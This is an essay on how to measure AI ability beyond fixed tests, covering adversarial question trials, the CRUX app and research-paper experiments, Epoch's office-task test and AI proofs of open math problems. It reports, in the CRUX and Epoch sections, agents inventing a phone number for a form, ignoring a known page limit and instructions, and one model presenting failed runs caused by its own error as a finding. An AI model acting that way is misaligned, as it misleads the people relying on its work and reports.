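| Plus computer-written questions | 94.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| Plus many more computer-written questions | 94.3 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Training on people's adversarial questions doubled the model's score on old failures, but writers found new ones almost as easily as before. Adding computer-written questions raised that score by only five points but halved how often writers fooled the model. The last two models tie on both fixed tests, yet people fooled one of them noticeably more often. The effort needed to fool a model may reveal differences that fixed tests miss, as the paper suggests, or some of these gaps may be due to chance. Repeating the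 trial with new writers would help settle the question.

There seems to be no published trial of this kind on models from 2025 or 2026. Such a trial would need experts instead of crowd workers, each working for a fixed amount of time, because an expert who can stop at will may give up sooner against a stronger model. The organizers would log every attempt, including questions the writer abandoned after seeing the model's answer. Other experts would then solve the questions without knowing which model was tested or how it answered. Hiding a model's identity from the question writers is harder than it was in 2021, since many people recognize the leading models by their style and speed. It would help to show short answers in a standard format, with the same delay for every model.

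Such a trial would be affordable. If experts take an average of four hours to find a valid failure in an older model and eight hours in a newer one, a trial with 25 experts per model, each working for eight hours, would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At $100 an hour, their time would cost $40,000, plus the cost of checking the failures. This estimate assumes that failures are independent and the experts equally skilled, so a real trial would need more people.

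To show that effort tracks ability, the organizers should include at least four or five models whose ranking by ability is already clear from other evidence. The hours needed to find a failure should rise with ability in several subjects. The organizers should also retest one old model a year later with new experts. If its failures then take twice as long to find, something other than the model has changed.

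The strictest check would compare the effort needed to fool each model with its error rate on a random sample of new questions not written to fool a model. If a model that takes four times as long to fool also makes roughly a quarter as many errors, effort measures ability on that kind of work. If models that take longer to fool make fewer errors, but not proportionally fewer, as in *Beat the AI*, effort can rank models but can't show how much they have improved. If two models make equally many ordinary errors but one takes ten times as long to fool, the competition has measured how hard that model's errors are to find.

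## What happens when open-ended work is judged directly

A counterexample works only if someone can tell that the model's answer is wrong, which is difficult for a week-long project with no agreed answer. Testers can instead give a model the whole project and have people examine the result. They have done this with a phone app, two research papers and the everyday work of a research group, and mathematicians have given models unsolved problems. In mathematics, models have gone well beyond what fixed tests could measure, but on research papers and office work they have done much worse than you would expect from their test scores.

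### Five dimensions

Kapoor and colleagues describe a range of evaluations that starts with single questions, passes through chats and agent benchmarks, and ends with open-world evaluations. They place an evaluation in this range by asking about five things:

- **Openness:** does the model deal with real users, services or platforms, or does it work in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment)?
- **Complexity and duration:** would the task take a person days or weeks, with many steps that depend on one another?
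- **Number of tasks:** are there few enough for people to inspect each one closely?
- **Human intervention:** may people step in when something unrelated to the ability being tested blocks the model?
- **Method of evaluation:** does the verdict come mainly from reading logs of what the model did, or from an overall score?

No single feature decides whether a project counts as an evaluation of open-ended work. Kapoor and colleagues count Anthropic's C compiler project, even though it ran in a sandbox, because it was one long task that allowed human help and close inspection. They are more doubtful about Anthropic's search for security holes in the Firefox browser. The agents worked on real software, but the main aim was to fix the holes, so the project would count only if someone had publicly and systematically documented what the agents did.

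They also surveyed ten earlier evaluations of this kind. Agents stayed on track through long coding projects when people had set the projects up well. They were much worse at work that involved looking at a screen, where they could only manage tasks ten to a hundred times shorter. Reported costs ranged from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to how hard the task was.

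### An app in the App Store

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is the group's project for running open-world evaluations regularly. In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 used an agent program called OpenClaw and had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The researchers were more interested in the administrative steps, such as security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review, than in the code.

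The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. These checks cost $35 an hour at first, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days. Partway through, without being prompted, the agent began handing the checks to subagents (separate helpers it could start) and keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost to $3 an hour.

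People stepped in five times. Four were unavoidable, because Apple requires a person for some steps and OpenClaw crashed once. The agent caused the fifth by losing track of login details the researchers had given it. After asking for help, it found another key it already had and continued.

The logs also show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for a real one, which a pass/fail test would have missed. The researchers had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this.

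The experiment is good evidence that an agent could get a simple app published almost unaided, but much weaker evidence that it could make an app worth having. Apple's standard for approval is fairly low, since it accepted an app with a sound switch that does nothing and a store screenshot with obvious formatting errors. Apple also raised no serious objections, so the experiment didn't show how the agent would have responded to a rejection. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before announcing the experiment, in case people began submitting such apps in bulk.

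### Two research papers in six days

The second CRUX experiment did show how agents respond to rejection. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced shadow evaluation. Researchers supply the central question of a paper they have written but not yet made public. An agent tries to answer the question without seeing their paper and writes its own, which the researchers review as they would a conference submission.

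Unlike in most tests of research ability, the agent can't look up the findings or have seen them in its training data, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question. In First Proof, the mathematics test whose graders met at Harvard in June 2026, mathematicians similarly supply the results that models try to prove.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect changes in the kind of data that reaches a model built for tables. For each paper, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 for its own running costs, plus credits for experiments on rented chips. It could search the web, start subagents and have AI tools review its drafts.

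Before the experiment, the researchers asked twelve collaborators to predict what would happen. (One of them left one question unanswered, so some of the counts are out of 11.)

| Possible outcome | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A paper worth at least a "weak accept" | 30% chance (median) | The reviewers rejected both papers |
| A more modest finding of interest to the authors | 60% chance (median) | Both reviewers noted some |
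| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't take | 10 of 12 expected them | Both agents took them |
| A loop of errors that the agent couldn't fix | 9 of 11 expected one | The agents fixed all but one technical fault |
| Cherry-picked results | 7 of 11 expected them | The researchers found none |

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the paper on personas a 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the other paper a 1. Africa called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Nguyen's main complaint was that the agent had tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data, found that none worked, and illogically concluded that no method of that kind could.

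Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and noticed that the first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults on the rented machines, so engineering was not what held them back.

### How the research went wrong

The agent working on personas had planned to spend 42 hours exploring different approaches, but settled on one after 5 hours. The other agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. Both agents ruled out their early ideas with small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. Each started with its most ambitious idea, so giving up ideas too quickly was bound to leave it with a weak one.

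A subagent reviewed each finished draft, seeing only that draft, and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better experiment. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool, which had recommended acceptance.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about both. The AI reviewer's verdicts therefore don't show that models can already judge research better than they can do it. Testing the reviewer would require giving it some good papers too.

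Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. One declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected its paper again. The researchers gave both agents an extra day (included in the six) and asked them to rewrite their papers because the first versions were almost unreadable. The rewritten papers still exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which the agents knew about.

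Kirgis and colleagues sort these problems into five failure modes: poor judgment of what counts as publishable, unimaginative responses to flaws in the research design, failure to back out of dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and gradual neglect of instructions. Some coauthors attribute these failures to a lack of creativity, while others blame faulty reasoning or a tendency to get locked into a belief.

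The agent software could also have been to blame, so the researchers repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It did find a real dataset, a clear improvement, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution.

### What two rejections are worth

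An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Someone who gave each paper a 30 percent chance should have expected two rejections about half the time, so the rejections alone give little reason to revise that forecast. The details are more informative, because neither paper came close to acceptance and the same faults appeared in runs with different questions and different models.

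Kirgis and colleagues had no human comparison, however. When METR had maintainers review AI-written code, it also gave them human-written code that their projects had already accepted, and the maintainers rejected about a third of it. A similar check would be to give a graduate student the same question and six days, then have the same reviewers judge both papers without knowing who wrote which. The student might well fail too. The original authors had worked on their papers for months, though Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents only one question from each.

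The reviewers also had reasons to be harsh. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had answered the same questions in their own way, and they are coauthors of the study. The people who ran it disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. In their favor, much the same group reported the app experiment as a success, and they published the reviews and one of the two sets of logs for others to check.

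Conference standards are unreliable. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. This inconsistency matters most for borderline papers, and the papers discussed above were not borderline.

The result's main limitation now is its age. Kirgis and colleagues published it in July 2026, and even then they couldn't test the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had restricted its abilities in advanced AI research. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models and more papers. The result might be different, since newer models' designs for AI evaluations had risen to around the acceptable level in METR's November results.

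### A research group tests models on its own jobs

Epoch AI has more recent evidence from a wider range of work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another's work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model. At 65 percent, somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it.

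One mistake shows why judging open-ended work can take an expert. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it.

The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a style from examples, which fits the CRUX results. The 65 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how close the models are to doing these jobs, because the requirements they met may have been the easy ones.

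Hong's November test included the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index and ended the same way. So a high rank on the index evidently doesn't mean that a model can do this kind of work unsupervised.

But Epoch had also dropped chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing the task was a mild form of adversarial filtering. If it had stayed in as a twelfth task with a score of 100, the leaders' average would have risen only from 65 to about 68, but the headline result would have changed from no tasks automated to one in twelve. If Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, models could take over most of the office's work while the test's count of automated tasks stays at zero. To measure progress, Epoch would have to keep counting the tasks it has retired.

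### Problems that nobody had solved

Mathematics offers a different way to judge new work, because a proof can be checked even if nobody knew beforehand what it would look like. GPT-6 Astra missed only about one problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so that test can measure almost no further improvement. Unsolved problems can still measure it, and Epoch AI has collected some in FrontierMath: Open Problems.

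In autumn 2026, AI settled several questions that had been open for decades. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast certain computations can be. One was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of $n$ numbers takes about $n^2$ steps. The new method takes about $n^{1.9992}$. Ignoring constant factors, that saves less than 2 percent even for a billion numbers, but the assumption was that no such saving was possible. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

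The next day OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The proof implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient method can give even slightly better approximations than the standard ones, unless a widely held belief about computation is wrong. In Scott Aaronson's account, *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, says the proof uses a completely new construction.

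On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Riemann proposed in 1859 that the number of primes up to any given point stays very close to a certain estimate. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in that language. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day and confirmed that every step was valid.

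### Why a proof is strong evidence of ability

Most doubts about test scores don't apply to these results. The answers can't have leaked, because nobody had them, and there is no answer key that could contain errors. A lucky guess also won't produce millions of lines of reasoning that pass a check.

People still have to judge whether the statement in Lean is the one they wanted proved. Yates raised this issue in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) on the day of the announcement, before the independent checks. By the next day, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative had endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

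But the result also reflects Alpöge's ability. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, he steered the search himself, beginning with a simpler version of the problem, and Claude made a key suggestion near the end. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so Claude's help probably mattered a great deal. Still, the result shows what Claude can do with an expert who knows where to look, not what it would have done alone.

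### Why it is weak evidence of rate or breadth

A list of solved problems leaves out the ones that models tried and failed to solve. We would expect five famous results from either a 50 percent success rate on ten problems or a 1 percent success rate on 500. Readers of the announcements don't know which is closer to the truth, though the companies may.

FrontierMath Erdős does report its failures, and on the small budget it allows, the best model solved only two of its 68 problems. Most attempts on a fixed list of open problems failed in the same year that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. The two results are compatible because the teams behind the famous proofs could choose their problems, spend far more and have experts work with the model.

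A low success rate also matters less in mathematics, where a computer can check every attempt, than in Epoch's work, where someone has to read every draft.

A proof is also weak evidence that an AI can do other kinds of work well. The method may be entirely new, as Moshkovitz thinks it was for the Unique Games Conjecture, but the goal was fixed in advance and a program could check whether it had been met. Neither was true of the NeurIPS papers, where the agents had to decide what would count as a good answer. Even in areas that are easy to grade, the best model for mathematics may not be the best for other work. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra had set a record on the mathematical part of Epoch's index while trailing Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

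The Riemann proof is an example of uneven ability. Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Africa and Nguyen had similar complaints about far shorter papers. A proof-checker accepts correct reasoning however badly it reads, so success in Lean is no evidence that a model can explain what it has found.

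### Selected successes and selected failures

Examples of a model's best work can be selectively reported, just as examples of its worst mistakes can. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. Sakana avoided this problem with its AI Scientist by disclosing that it had entered three of the system's papers in a workshop and that one had scored above the acceptance threshold.

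A showcase of successes exaggerates typical performance, just as a list of failures understates it. But a verified success is better evidence of what a model can do than a failure is of what it can't, because a failure may be due to the prompt or the budget, while a model is very unlikely to prove a hard theorem by accident.

This advantage shrinks when people have to judge whether the work succeeded. Anthropic's C compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw something well short of what a good compiler engineer would produce. Both views were reasonable because nobody had said beforehand what the project was supposed to demonstrate. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that testers state this at the start and publish the costs, logs and human interventions.

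Even a careful showcase can't rank models, because two runs of the same model may differ more than two models do. If one agent writes acceptable papers 40 percent of the time and another 10 percent, testers would need about 32 papers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Based on the cost of the two CRUX runs with Opus 4.8, the computing would cost about $45,000 per agent. It would be harder to find 32 teams with unpublished papers, each willing to spend days reviewing an AI's attempt at the question their own paper addresses.
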